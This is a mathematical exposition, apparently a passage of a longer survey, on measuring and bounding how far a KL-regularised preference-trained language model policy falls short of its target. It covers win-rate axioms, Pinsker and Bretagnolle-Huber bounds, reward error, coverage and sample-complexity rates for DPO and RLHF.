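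The *regularised reward gap* subtracts the difference in penalties from the difference in rewards. The target's expected reward is 0.250 higher, but its KL penalty is 0.199 higher, which leaves a gap of 0.051. This gap equals β KL(π || π*_β), so it is never negative and is zero only at the target. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a version for sequences of decisions, which sums the divergence at each step along the paths the learned policy takes. For a language model, each token is a step. No other measure in the table is enough to show that a policy has reached the target, so this gap is the best one for proofs and for deciding when an optimiser has converged.

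The regularised gap doesn't, however, show how much people would notice. It and S both round to 0.051 only by coincidence. Against the target for β = 0.5, the learned policy has a preference gap of 0.135 and an anchored gap of 0.133, but a regularised gap of 0.268. A small regularised gap also doesn't imply a high reward. When the penalty is strong, the target is close to the reference, so a policy can be near the target and still give poor answers. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that an algorithm whose regularised regret (the sum of these gaps over the rounds of learning) grows only logarithmically may still fall short of the best possible ordinary regret.

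### The case for win rates

The measures in the table differ in more than scale, so a principle for choosing among them would help. Zhang and Ranganath defend win rates using two conditions. In their setting, an evaluation takes a policy, a distribution of prompts and an opponent, which they call the anchor, and returns a number.

*Preference-consistency* applies when there is a single prompt, the policy always gives the response y, and the anchor always gives y′. It requires the score to be h(P(y ≻ y′)) for some strictly increasing function h. Without this condition, a policy could score well by always giving the response people like less.

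*Prevalence-consistency* requires the score of a mixture of policies, prompts or anchors to be the weighted average of its parts' scores. Each comparison then counts in proportion to how often it would occur.

Their proposition is that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

score(π) = E[h(P(y ≻ y′))], with y from π and y′ from the anchor,

where the expectation also runs over prompts. Zhang and Ranganath call this an *h-win rate*. The proof is short. Any distribution over responses is a mixture of policies that always give one response, and the same goes for anchors and prompts. Prevalence-consistency therefore breaks the score into a weighted sum over triples of one prompt, one response and one opposing response. By preference-consistency, each triple contributes h(P(y ≻ y′)), and the weighted sum is the expectation above. In the other direction, an expectation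 of this form plainly satisfies both conditions.

The proposition rules out some common evaluations, including the share of labelled pairs that a policy's implied rewards rank correctly. For example, the policy (0.201, 0.300, 0.499) makes A slightly more likely than the reference does, and C slightly less likely. Its implied rewards therefore put all three responses in the right order, which gives it perfect ranking accuracy, but the target would still beat it 63% of the time. Ranking accuracy fails prevalence-consistency because it ignores how often the policy gives each response.

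The regularised objective also fails prevalence-consistency. Policies that always answer A, B or C score 0.391, −0.204 and −0.693 on it. Under prevalence-consistency, the learned policy should score the average of these, weighted by how often it gives each answer, which is −0.113. It scores 0.976. The difference of 1.089 is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its answers. The KL penalty rewards this spread, which is a property of the whole distribution and not of any single comparison. The regularised gap therefore measures something that people's preferences between responses don't contain, though this doesn't make it a bad measure.

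The function h determines how much a near-certain win is worth compared with a narrow one. With h(p) = p, the score is the ordinary win rate, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as much as one from 0.89 to 0.99. Other choices weight parts of the scale differently, which can change which of two policies scores higher. For example, one policy might always answer B, while another answers A 51% of the time and C 49% of the time. The first has the higher ordinary win rate against the reference, 0.569 to 0.561, but the second has the higher expected reward, 1.02 to 1. The reference often answers C, which B already beats comfortably, so the second policy gains little in win rate from A's extra point of reward.

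Expected reward is the h-win rate when h is the logit function, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which is the inverse of σ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logit turns each win probability back into a difference in rewards, so the score is the expected reward of π minus that of the anchor. For the target and the learned policy, this is 1.350 − 1.100 = 0.250. Replacing p − 1/2 with logit(p) in S therefore gives the plain reward gap. If preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average logit still exists, but it can no longer be written as one policy's expected reward minus the other's.

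S also qualifies because it is a win rate with its sign reversed and 1/2 added. With the target as the anchor, the learned policy's ordinary win rate is P(π ≻ π*_β) = 1/2 − S(π).

How strongly this supports S depends on whether one accepts the conditions, especially prevalence-consistency. That condition requires averaging, so it excludes any evaluation that gives extra weight to a policy's worst answers, which a developer worried about rare harmful outputs might reasonably want. The proposition also does not determine h or the anchor, so those choices need separate reasons. S uses the ordinary win rate because it is in the units of the labels, and the target because it is the policy that training was meant to reach.

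### Linearity and sign

Since the target stays fixed while π varies, S is an average of one number per response:

S(π) = Σ π(y) s(y), where s(y) = P(π*_β ≻ y) − 1/2.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses a compact notation that makes this easy to see. Write the policies as vectors and the preference probabilities as a matrix **P**, with 1/2 on the diagonal. Then P(π ≻ π′) = πᵀ**P**π′, which is linear in each policy when the other is fixed. In the example, s is −0.136 for A, 0.081 for B and 0.269 for C, and the learned policy's gap is

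0.4 × (−0.136) + 0.3 × 0.081 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.051.

Linearity makes S easy to estimate, because averages over sampled responses converge to it. It also means that good answers can cancel bad ones. If a developer sent 27% of requests to a policy that always answers A and the rest to the learned policy, the combined policy would be (0.563, 0.218, 0.218). Its preference gap is zero even though it differs from the target, and its regularised reward gap is 0.015.

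The sign follows from the same formula. The target's chance of beating a single response y is the average of σ(r(y′) − r(y)) over the target's responses y′. This falls as r(y) rises, so the response with the highest reward has the lowest s(y). A policy's S is the average of s(y) over its responses, so no policy has a smaller S than the greedy policy, which always gives the highest-reward response. The target's own S is zero, so the lowest s(y) cannot be above zero, and it is below zero whenever the target's responses differ in reward. The argument applies to each prompt separately.

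In the example, the greedy policy beats the target 63.6% of the time, so its S is −0.136. Its regularised reward gap is 0.637, more than twelve times that of the learned policy. The two measures disagree because the greedy policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.609, compared with 0.323 for the target. This divergence allows the greedy policy to give better answers, and people comparing two answers see that improvement but not the KL penalty.

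Less extreme policies can also have a negative S. Measured against the target for β = 2, the ordinary learned policy has S = −0.015 and a regularised gap of 0.009. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.124, compared with 0.084 for the target, so it has moved too far. A developer who finds a negative S should therefore check the KL divergence next. A policy can in principle beat the target without going further from the reference, because the target maximises expected reward at its KL divergence, not win probability. In the example at β = 1, however, no policy within the target's KL divergence of 0.323 beats it more than 50.01% of the time.

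S can therefore measure a shortfall, but it cannot be used as a training objective for reaching the target. Minimising S leads to the greedy policy at every β, so an optimiser would go past the target. Minimising its absolute value would stop at the first policy with S = 0, such as the mixture (0.563, 0.218, 0.218). Adding a KL penalty with weight λ gives an optimum proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*_β)/λ), which is IPO's optimum with the target as the opponent. At λ = 0.205 this optimum is (0.535, 0.279, 0.186), which is close to the target but not equal to it.

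## Bounding the gap by total variation and KL divergence

The preference gap depends on people's preferences, which are expensive to collect. Total variation and KL divergence depend only on the probabilities that two policies give to responses. If the learned policy is close to the target by either measure, S must also be small. The size of the bound on S depends on which inequality is used, and the best-known one gives no useful bound beyond a distance that language models easily exceed.

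### From total variation to the gap

Start from the formula for S as a sum of differences:

S(π) = Σ [π*_β(y) − π(y)] P(y ≻ π).

Both policies' probabilities add up to one, so the positive differences add up to TV and the negative ones to −TV. Each difference is multiplied by a win probability between 0 and 1. S is therefore largest if the responses that the target gives more often always win and the others always lose, in which case the sum is TV. The opposite case gives −TV, so

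|S(π)| ≤ TV(π*_β, π).

Averaging both sides over prompts preserves the inequality. In the example, TV is 0.129 and S is 0.051, so the bound is about 2.5 times S.

Part of the slack comes from overlap. The two policies have probability 1 − TV in common, and when both draw from this common part, neither has an advantage. Write t for TV and split each policy into the common part, min(π*_β(y), π(y)), and a remainder with probability t. Both policies draw from the common part with probability (1 − t)², and the target then wins half of the time. In all other cases, the most it can do is always win. Its win probability is therefore at most

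(1 − t)²/2 + 1 − (1 − t)² = 1/2 + t − t²/2,

and the same argument with the policies swapped gives |S| ≤ t − t²/2.

This bound cannot be lowered without further assumptions. Suppose one response always beats a second, which always beats a third. If the target policy gives the first with probability t and otherwise the second, while the learned policy gives the third with probability t and otherwise the second, then S is exactly t − t²/2. Under the Bradley-Terry model no win is certain, so real policies can only approach this value. When averaging over prompts, the bound also holds with the average TV in place of t, because t − t²/2 is concave.

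Accounting for the overlap lowers the bound only from 0.129 to 0.121 in the example, but it matters much more for policies that are far apart. At t = 1, the sharpened bound is 1/2, the largest value S can take, while the basic bound is 1.

Noise in the labels accounts for most of the slack. Let R be the range of rewards among the responses whose probabilities differ. Against an opponent with reward s, the best of these responses wins more often than the worst by σ(r_max − s) − σ(r_min − s). This difference is largest when the opponent is exactly halfway between them, where it equals σ(R/2) − σ(−R/2) = tanh(R/4). The win probabilities in the formula for S therefore span at most tanh(R/4), not the full interval from 0 to 1, and

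|S(π)| ≤ tanh(R/4) × TV(π*_β, π).

The example has R = 2, so the factor tanh(R/4) is 0.462 and the bound is 0.060, close to the true gap of 0.051. Combining the two arguments gives a bound of t(1 − t) tanh(R/4) + t² [σ(R) − 1/2], or 0.058 in the example. The factor rises to 0.76 for R = 4 and 0.96 for R = 8, so a few extreme rewards are enough to make the factor useless. The tanh bound holds for any opponent, so it also covers the anchored gap.

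### From KL divergence to total variation

Summing differences over every possible response is hopeless for a language model, so TV itself usually has to be bounded. KL divergence is the natural quantity to use, since β KL(π || π*_β) is the regularised reward gap. *Pinsker's inequality* states that TV ≤ √(KL/2). Together with the basic bound, it gives a chain from the regularised objective to the win probability:

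|S(π)| ≤ TV(π*_β, π) ≤ √(KL(π || π*_β)/2) = √([J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π)] / (2β)).

To prove Pinsker's inequality, let E be the event that the response is one the learned policy gives more often than the target does. Let a be the probability of E under the learned policy and b its probability under the target, so that a − b = TV. Recording only whether E happened throws away information, which cannot increase a KL divergence. Hence

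KL(π || π*_β) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

It remains to show that the right side is at least 2(a − b)². Both expressions are zero at b = a. As b falls, the right side grows at the rate (a − b)/(b(1 − b)), and 2(a − b)² grows at the rate 4(a − b). Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, the first rate is at least as large as the second, which completes the proof.

In the example, E is the event that the response is B or C, which has probability 0.6 under the learned policy and 0.471 under the target. The KL divergence between the full distributions is 0.0512. After B and C are merged it is 0.0335, and 2 TV² is 0.0333. So almost all of the difference between the full KL divergence and 2 TV² comes from merging B, whose probability under the learned policy is nearly right, with C, whose probability is much too high. Pinsker's bound on S is 0.160, about three times the true value. If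 we know that R = 2, we can multiply the bound by 0.462, which lowers it to 0.074.

With many prompts, Pinsker's inequality applies to each one, and the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, by Jensen's inequality. The chain therefore holds with the average KL divergence. Averaging this way loosens the bound only slightly when the prompts have similar divergences, but it can loosen it a lot when a few prompts account for most of the average. If one prompt in ten has a KL divergence of 0.5 and the other nine have zero, the average of √(KL/2) is 0.05, while the bound from the average divergence is 0.158.

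Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use the same steps for a different purpose. Their method weights the tokens in DPO using the model's own attention. They have no exact formula for the optimum of the weighted objective, so they bound the TV between that optimum and the policy their formula does give. They use DPO's ordinary optimum as an intermediate point. The regularised gap gives the KL divergence, Pinsker's inequality turns that into a bound on TV, and Jensen's inequality handles the average over prompts.

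The bound is proportional to √(δCL), where L is the typical response length, δ is the largest relative deviation of a token's weight from the average, and C is the largest change in any token's log-probability from the reference. Huang and colleagues call the theorem a "rigorous theoretical safety net", and the bound does shrink to zero as the weights become equal. But TV can't exceed 1, and for responses of 250 tokens the bound is below 1 only if δC is less than 0.001. In one of their training sets, the preferred responses average 269 tokens and the largest weight in a response averages 0.124, 33 times an equal share. With δ at about 32, the bound would be informative only if every token's probability stayed within about 0.003% of the reference's, which would rule out any useful amount of training.

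### Where the bounds become empty

S is at most 1/2, because the target can at most win every comparison. Pinsker's bound reaches 1/2 when the KL divergence reaches 1/2, so at or above that divergence it does not restrict S any further.

A KL divergence of 1/2 is small for whole responses. The divergence between two policies' responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 0.002 per token adds up to 1/2 over 250 tokens. We should not assume that training will routinely come that close to the target. For comparison, Kruzhilov's runs moved more than 0.5 per token away from the reference at some settings.

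Pinsker's inequality gives no information about how often the target would win once the regularised reward gap reaches β/2. Huang and colleagues trained with β = 0.005, which puts this threshold at 0.0025 reward points. A policy trained with that β could be within 0.01 points of the best possible regularised objective and still be past the threshold.

The *Bretagnolle-Huber inequality* looks like a remedy, because it always stays below 1:

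TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)).

Its proof uses the overlap B = Σ √(π(y) π*_β(y)). By Jensen's inequality, log B is at least half the expected value of log(π*_β(y)/π(y)) under the learned policy, which is −KL/2. The product of two probabilities equals the smaller times the larger, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives B² ≤ Σ min(π, π*_β) × Σ max(π, π*_β) = (1 − TV)(1 + TV). Therefore exp(−KL) ≤ B² ≤ 1 − TV², which rearranges to the inequality.

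Bretagnolle-Huber is worse than Pinsker when combined with the basic bound |S| ≤ TV. The resulting bound exceeds 1/2, and is therefore vacuous, once the KL divergence passes log(4/3) ≈ 0.288. Bretagnolle-Huber is more useful with the sharpened bound TV − TV²/2, which is below 1/2 for every TV below 1, so the combination always gives some information. But it gives a tighter bound on TV than Pinsker only when the KL divergence is above 1.59, and by then the sharpened bound already allows an S of 0.494. The target could then win up to 99.4% of comparisons, so the bound is almost uninformative.

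### A tighter bound from the limits on reward improvement

A more effective tool comes from research on the opposite end of training, the distance from the reference. Experiments with language models had found that the gain in reward over the reference grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed why it cannot grow faster under a common condition. If rewards under the reference are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then

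E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ² KL(π || π_ref)).

For bounded rewards, Pinsker's inequality already limits the gain in reward to a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic, because a typical reward model ends in a linear layer whose output can be any number. The square-root bound does not depend on the training method, so a better algorithm cannot exceed it, though a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails could allow larger gains. In the example, the rewards have a range of 2, which guarantees σ² ≤ 1, and the learned policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.124. Its reward could therefore have risen by at most 0.498, and it rose by 0.4.

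The square root means diminishing returns for someone trying to improve a model, since quadrupling the divergence at most doubles the guaranteed ceiling. It also makes a shortfall harder to bound tightly near the target, because halving the bound on S requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter.

The inequality holds for any pair of distributions and any sub-Gaussian quantity, so we can replace the reference with the target and the reward with P(y ≻ π*_β), the chance that response y beats the target. The difference in expectations is then −S. We still need a value for σ².

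The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. Its probabilities are the same as if each response received its reward plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution and the higher total won. Draw a response from the target, add its noise, and look up the percentile of the total among all such totals. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and a uniform variable on that interval is sub-Gaussian with σ² = 1/12. For a given response y, P(y ≻ π*_β) is the average of its percentile over the noise. Averaging can only reduce the spread, so the same σ² works. This gives

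|S(π)| ≤ √(KL(π || π*_β)/6),

which is lower than Pinsker's bound by a factor of √3. In the example it is 0.092. The argument also works with the roles of the two policies exchanged, so one may use whichever KL divergence is smaller. Here that is KL(π*_β || π) = 0.048, and the bound falls to 0.089.

The table compares the bounds on S. A dash marks an empty bound. The sharpened column gives TV − TV²/2, with TV set to the smaller of its Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber limits.

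| KL divergence | Pinsker | Bretagnolle-Huber | Sharpened | √(KL/6) | Largest possible S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.051 | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.470 | 0.291 | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.274 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.457 | 0.408 | 0.365 |
| 2 | – | – | 0.498 | – | 0.450 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.49999 | – | 0.498 |

The last column repeats the percentile argument with the exact uniform distribution in place of the normal approximation. No bound that uses only the KL divergence can be lower, because some pairs of policies come arbitrarily close to this one. For example, the target could choose evenly among thousands of responses with widely spaced rewards, while the learned policy favours the worse ones by a factor that grows exponentially with their rank. For large divergences, the last column is about 1/2 − e^(−1−KL). If all we know is that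 the KL divergence is 5, the target might win 99.8% of comparisons.

Best-of-n sampling, a method used in practice, provides a test of the new bound. It draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh proves that its KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, under fairly mild conditions on the reward. If labels are noiseless and no two responses tie, a fresh response from the reference beats the best of n only when it is the best of all n + 1, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). For n = 4 that is 80%, or 0.3 above one half. The KL divergence is then at most 0.636. At that value Pinsker's bound gives no useful limit, but √(KL/6) is 0.326, so the new bound limits the win rate to at most 82.6%.

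Pinsker's bound is not enough for long responses, because much of the KL divergence between the learned policy and the target may be unrelated to quality. Suppose response A in the example comes in two wordings that people like equally. The reference and the target use both wordings equally often, but the learned policy uses only the first. S is still 0.051, but KL(π || π*_β) rises from 0.051 to 0.328 and Pinsker's bound rises from 0.160 to 0.405.

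Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison depends only on the two rewards, so one can merge all responses with equal reward and apply any of these bounds to the two distributions of *rewards*. Merging never increases TV or KL divergence, and here it removes the effect of wording differences that don't change the reward. For a model that could phrase the same answer in millions of ways, this may be the only version of the bounds that can be informative. It requires knowing the rewards, at least well enough to tell which responses are equally good.

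### Reading the bound backwards

An upper bound on S in terms of TV is also a lower bound on TV in terms of S. Solving |S| ≤ TV − TV²/2 for TV gives

TV(π*_β, π) ≥ 1 − √(1 − 2|S(π)|).

If the target wins 60% of comparisons, S is 0.1 and TV must be at least 0.106. This means one policy gives some set of responses at least 10.6 percentage points more often than the other. With several prompts, the set can differ from prompt to prompt, and the 10.6 points is an average across them. A 75% win rate implies a TV of at least 0.293, and a 90% win rate implies at least 0.553.

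These figures allow for noiseless labels, so they understate the distance when preferences are noisy. For example, if rewards span only two points, a 60% win rate implies a TV of at least 0.225, because the policies must differ more to produce the same win rate.

The KL bound can be reversed in the same way. Since |S| ≤ √(KL/6), the KL divergence is at least 6S², and the regularised reward gap is at least 6βS². If the target wins 60% of the time, the learned policy is therefore at least 0.06β below the best possible score on the objective it was trained for, however good the optimiser's loss curve looked.

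The reversed bound works in only one direction, so we can infer nothing about the distance from S = 0. The mixture (0.563, 0.218, 0.218) has S = 0 because its better and worse answers cancel, but its TV from the target is about 0.07. TV can even be close to 1 when S = 0, for example if two wordings are equally good and the target almost always uses one while the learned policy always uses the other.

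### From total variation to reward

Learning theorists often need to convert TV into a loss of reward rather than a loss of comparisons. Misra and colleagues prove two such results for their expected editing cost, which lies between 0 and c_max. By their first lemma, if the average TV from the target is at most ε, the policy's expected cost exceeds the target's by at most 2εc_max.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. The proof sums the absolute differences in probability, which come to 2 TV, but the costs all have the same sign, so the positive and negative differences partly cancel when multiplied by them. The argument above for S gives the bound εc_max instead. In the example, the corresponding bound is the reward range times TV, or 2 × 0.129 = 0.258, and the true gap in expected reward is 0.250. TV is a much better guide to the reward gap here than to S, because almost all the misplaced probability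 is on the best and worst responses.

The regularised gap is harder to control. Suppose the learned policy gives a response with probability ε that neither the reference nor the target ever gives. TV may be no more than ε, but the KL penalty is infinite. To exclude such cases, Misra and colleagues assume bounded density ratios: for every policy they consider, |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| is at most V_max/β. Their second lemma then limits the regularised gap to 2ε(c_max + V_max). (The last lines of the published proof have π*_β where they need π_ref, but the lemma is correct as stated.)

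That limit can be very loose. If we consider only the example's reference, learned and target policies, V_max is 1.027 and the lemma gives a limit of 0.78 on the regularised gap, which is actually 0.051. Longer responses loosen the limit further, because log ratios add up over tokens. A response of 250 tokens, each 10% more likely than under the reference, has a log ratio of 24.

A response that appears with probability ε can make the policy lose at most a fraction ε of its comparisons, however unlikely it is under the reference, so S doesn't require bounded ratios. This is a practical advantage of measuring the shortfall in wins, but it also means that a rare response barely changes S, even one that a developer might care about a great deal.

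Misra and colleagues bound TV using the way users edit responses, which requires neither KL divergence nor a density ratio. They assume that users change any draft into the best response with probability at least γ. They also assume that edits between any two responses balance, meaning that the probability of changing y into y′ divided by the probability of changing y′ into y equals the target's probability of y′ divided by its probability of y. Under these assumptions, one round of edits multiplies the TV from the target by at most 1 − γ. The reference in the example has a TV of 0.329. With γ = 0.3, the edited responses would have a TV of at most 0.230, and the target's win probability against them would exceed one half by at most 0.106.

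He and colleagues also bound TV, but from the greedy policy. They assume that log ratios are bounded and that the best response to each prompt has a reward at least Δ higher than any other, which makes the greedy policy unique. They prove that, with unlimited data, the TV shrinks exponentially in the number of DPO rounds, at a rate that increases with Δ/β. In the example, where Δ = 1, the TV from the greedy policy falls from 0.471 after one exact round at β = 1 to 0.199, 0.075 and 0.028 after the next three.

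A policy can be close to the greedy policy in total variation and still be far from the regularised target. After the first round, the policy matches the target for β = 1 exactly, and every later round moves it further away. By the fourth round, it is within 0.03 of the greedy policy but 0.44 from the target. The bounds on |S| still apply, and here they limit how often the learned policy can beat the target.

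## From training error to a bound on the win probability

After training a model, a developer does not know its total variation distance or KL divergence from the target. The developer can, however, reason about training errors, such as the reward model misjudging some responses or DPO's loss stopping above its minimum. The size of such an error limits how far the learned policy can be from the target, and therefore how often the target can beat it.

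### From reward error to S

Suppose training produces an estimated reward r̂ and then the exact optimum for it, a policy proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r̂(y)/β). The target has the same form with the true reward r. The logarithms of the weights, called logits, then differ by e(y)/β, where e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) is the reward error. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, quote a standard lemma for such pairs: the KL divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference in logits. They apply it to games between two policies, but it holds for any two distributions of this form. If no response has a reward error larger than Δ, then

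KL(π || π*_β) ≤ Δ² / (2β²), and by Pinsker's inequality |S(π)| ≤ Δ / (2β).

The lemma has a short proof. Writing out the divergence gives

KL(π || π*_β) = log E[exp(−(e(y) − ē)/β)], with y from π,

where ē is the average error under π. Hoeffding's lemma limits the right side to one eighth of the squared range of e/β, and that range is at most 2Δ/β. Only the spread of the errors matters, not their average.

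The sharper inequality |S| ≤ √(KL/6) lowers the bound to 0.289 Δ/β. The table shows both bounds for Δ = 0.1, with a dash where a bound is vacuous.

| β | Limit on KL | Δ/(2β) | 0.289 Δ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 0.289 |
| 0.05 | 2 | – | – |

A reward error of 0.1 can change the difference between two rewards by at most 0.2, which moves the predicted win probability for any comparison by at most five percentage points. Even with errors this small, at β = 0.1 we can only conclude that the target wins at most 79% of the time. The policy divides every reward error by β before exponentiating it, so small errors have a larger effect when the KL penalty is weak.

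A DPO policy is the exact optimum for its implied reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the same argument applies to DPO with that reward as r̂. It also applies to a PPO run that stopped early, whose implied reward includes both the reward model's error and the optimiser's error.

In the example, the learned policy implies rewards of 0.693, 0 and −0.511, and the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Adding 0.909 to all three implied rewards brings each within 0.398 of the true reward. The lemma bounds the KL divergence by 0.079, and its true value is 0.051. The bound on S is 0.199 with Pinsker's inequality and 0.115 with the sharper inequality, and the true value of S is 0.051.

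### Average error and coverage

A reward model learns from a limited sample of responses, so at best we can guarantee that its error is small on average over that sample, not on every response.

Suppose the reference in the example also gives, once in a thousand responses, a fourth answer D that is as bad as C. If people compare pairs of reference responses, D appears in about one comparison in 500 and has a 35% chance of winning it. Suppose D appears in just one comparison and wins. Maximum likelihood then keeps raising D's reward until something stops it. Suppose it stops at 8 and the other three estimates are exact. The root-mean-square error under the reference is then 0.25. But D's weight at β = 1 is 0.001 × e⁸ = 2.98, more than the other three weights together, so the learned policy gives D 52% of the time and S is 0.139. If the reward error were at most 0.25 on every response, S could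 not exceed 0.073.

Coverage assumptions exclude such cases by limiting how much more often the policies of interest give a response than the training data do. To see where they enter, move gradually from the target to the learned policy through the policies π_t proportional to π_ref(y) exp((r(y) + t e(y))/β), with t going from 0 to 1. The divergence between the two ends is

KL(π || π*_β) = (1/β²) ∫ t Var_t(e) dt,

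where Var_t is the variance of the reward error under π_t. Let v be its variance under the reference, and suppose no π_t gives any response more than C times as often as the reference does. Each Var_t is then at most C v, so

KL(π || π*_β) ≤ C v / (2β²), and |S(π)| ≤ √(C v / 12) / β.

The bound now uses √(C v), an average error multiplied by the square root of a coverage factor, in place of the uniform error Δ. In the case with D, C is 516 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

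*Single-policy coverage* requires the data to cover only the target. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the largest ratio π*_β(y)/π_ref(y), which is 2.6 in the example. *All-policy coverage* requires the data to cover every policy that training might return. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO's guarantees depend on this much stronger condition, because DPO treats its implied reward as exact. In the example with D, good coverage of the target is not enough, because training returns a different policy that the data cover badly.

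Ratios of probabilities can exaggerate the problem, since a reward model may generalise from one response to another. Zhang and colleagues use a measure that allows for this. For single responses, it is the largest possible ratio of the squared difference between two candidate reward functions on one response to their squared difference on the data. The value for D is 1,000 if the reward model can score D independently of everything else, but 2 if its architecture forces it to score D and C alike, because every comparison involving C is then also evidence about D. A language model will almost never repeat a whole response from its training data, so any realistic coverage assumption has to rely on this kind of generalisation.

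### From the loss to the gap

DPO's loss leads to a value for v. For one pair of responses, let m be the margin the policy implies and m* the true one. The expected loss is lowest at m*, and its second derivative is σ′(m), the slope of the logistic function. If no margin exceeds M in size, that slope is at least σ′(M), and the loss exceeds its minimum by at least ½σ′(M)(m − m*)². Drawing both responses from the reference makes the average of (m − m*)² equal to 2v. Hence

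v ≤ (excess loss) / σ′(M).

In the example, the target's expected loss is 0.581 and the learned policy's is 0.598. With M = 2, the excess of 0.017 means that v is at most 0.160; its true value is 0.105. With C = 2.6, this bound on v limits the KL divergence to at most 0.212 and S to at most 0.188. Each step is valid, but the final bound is almost four times the true value of S.

The larger difficulty is that the developer sees only the loss of 0.598. The floor of 0.581 comes from disagreement among labellers, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the true preferences. When the loss curve flattens, the developer therefore can't tell whether it has reached the floor or stopped above it.

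### How quickly more comparisons help

If the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, the squared error of the estimate usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The regularised reward gap is β times the KL divergence, so it is at most C v/(2β) and also shrinks as 1/n. The bound on S contains the square root of v, so it shrinks only as 1/√n.

Near the target, the regularised gap is quadratic in the deviation and S is linear, so this difference is not an artefact of the inequalities. Moving the learned policy halfway to the target halves S, from 0.051 to 0.025, and cuts the regularised gap to about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.013. Moving it nine tenths of the way reduces S to 0.005 and the regularised gap to 0.0006.

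Ji and colleagues prove the fast rate for a simpler type of data, in which the learner sees a noisy reward for each response. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the reference policy generated the responses, and that its probabilities are known. Their algorithm averages the observed rewards for each response and subtracts an allowance that is larger for responses it has rarely seen, a precaution called *pessimism*. It then takes the KL-regularised optimum. With k combinations of prompt and response and single-policy coverage C, the regularised gap is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

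- kC/(βn) if β is above √(kC/n), and
- √(kC/n) if β is below it.

They also prove that no algorithm has a better worst case, again up to logarithmic factors.

The slower rate doesn't give a useful bound on S. When β is below the threshold, dividing the second limit by β gives a KL bound of at least 1, so the bound on S is at least 0.41. The fast rate may also apply only after many samples. With 1,000 prompts, 100 possible responses to each, C = 10 and β = 0.1, reaching the threshold would take about 100 million samples, even ignoring the logarithms and constants.

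For actual comparisons with Bradley-Terry labels, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove a 1/n rate without any pessimism. Their method fits the reward by maximum likelihood and takes the optimum for it. If the true reward is one of N candidates, with values between 0 and 1, the regularised gap is at most ε with probability 1 − δ once

n ≥ (6/β) e^(2/β + 1) C log(N/δ) / ε.

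Here C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference, and it equals 1 if the reference generated both responses. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and β = 1, about 203,000 comparisons bring the regularised gap below 0.01, which limits S to 0.041. Halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons. At β = 0.1, the same limit on S requires 1.3 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, so the result is almost uninformative for models trained with weak penalties. The limit on rewards is also restrictive, because it means no response can beat another more than 73% of the time.

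The exponential factor comes from how Wu and colleagues obtain coverage. If all estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate optimum gives each response at most e^(1/β) times as often as the reference, and at least e^(−1/β) times as often. The reference therefore covers every policy that training could return, but it may give very little probability to responses that such a policy favours. A similar cap would have prevented the problem with response D. Limiting its estimated reward to 2, the highest true reward, would have cut its share from 52% to 0.3%.

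Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, for any method trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs from the reference, there are cases in which the expected KL(π*_β || π) is at least of order C/n for large n. The √(KL/6) bound on S holds for either direction of the divergence, so bounding S through this KL cannot give a rate faster than 1/√n.

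Kim and colleagues also explain why fresh comparisons help. If each round of DPO uses new pairs from the current policy, every improvement brings the sampling policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. For policies whose logits are linear in known features, they prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, as long as each batch is large enough for the initial coverage. Fresh sampling removes the coverage factor, but the error can't keep shrinking indefinitely with batches of a fixed size, because n yes-or-no labels carry only enough information to bring it down to order 1/√n.

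### Bounds against the greedy policy

Xu and colleagues bound the shortfall in expected reward from the greedy policy. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards, bounded probability ratios to the reference and a trainable class that contains the best policy. Up to constants, their bounds are:

| Method | Bound on the reward shortfall |
|---|---|
| Reward model, then PPO | β + √(q/n) + q/n + reward error |
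| DPO | e^(−c/β) + (1/β)√(q/n) + reference error |

The first term in each row comes from the KL penalty. The terms in q and n come from having finitely many comparisons. Here q is the VC index, which measures how varied the trainable policies are. The reward error is the root-mean-square error of the reward model. The reference error measures how far the reference policy in DPO's loss differs from the policy that generated the training responses. The bound for Xu and colleagues' own method contains the product of two such errors instead of either one alone.

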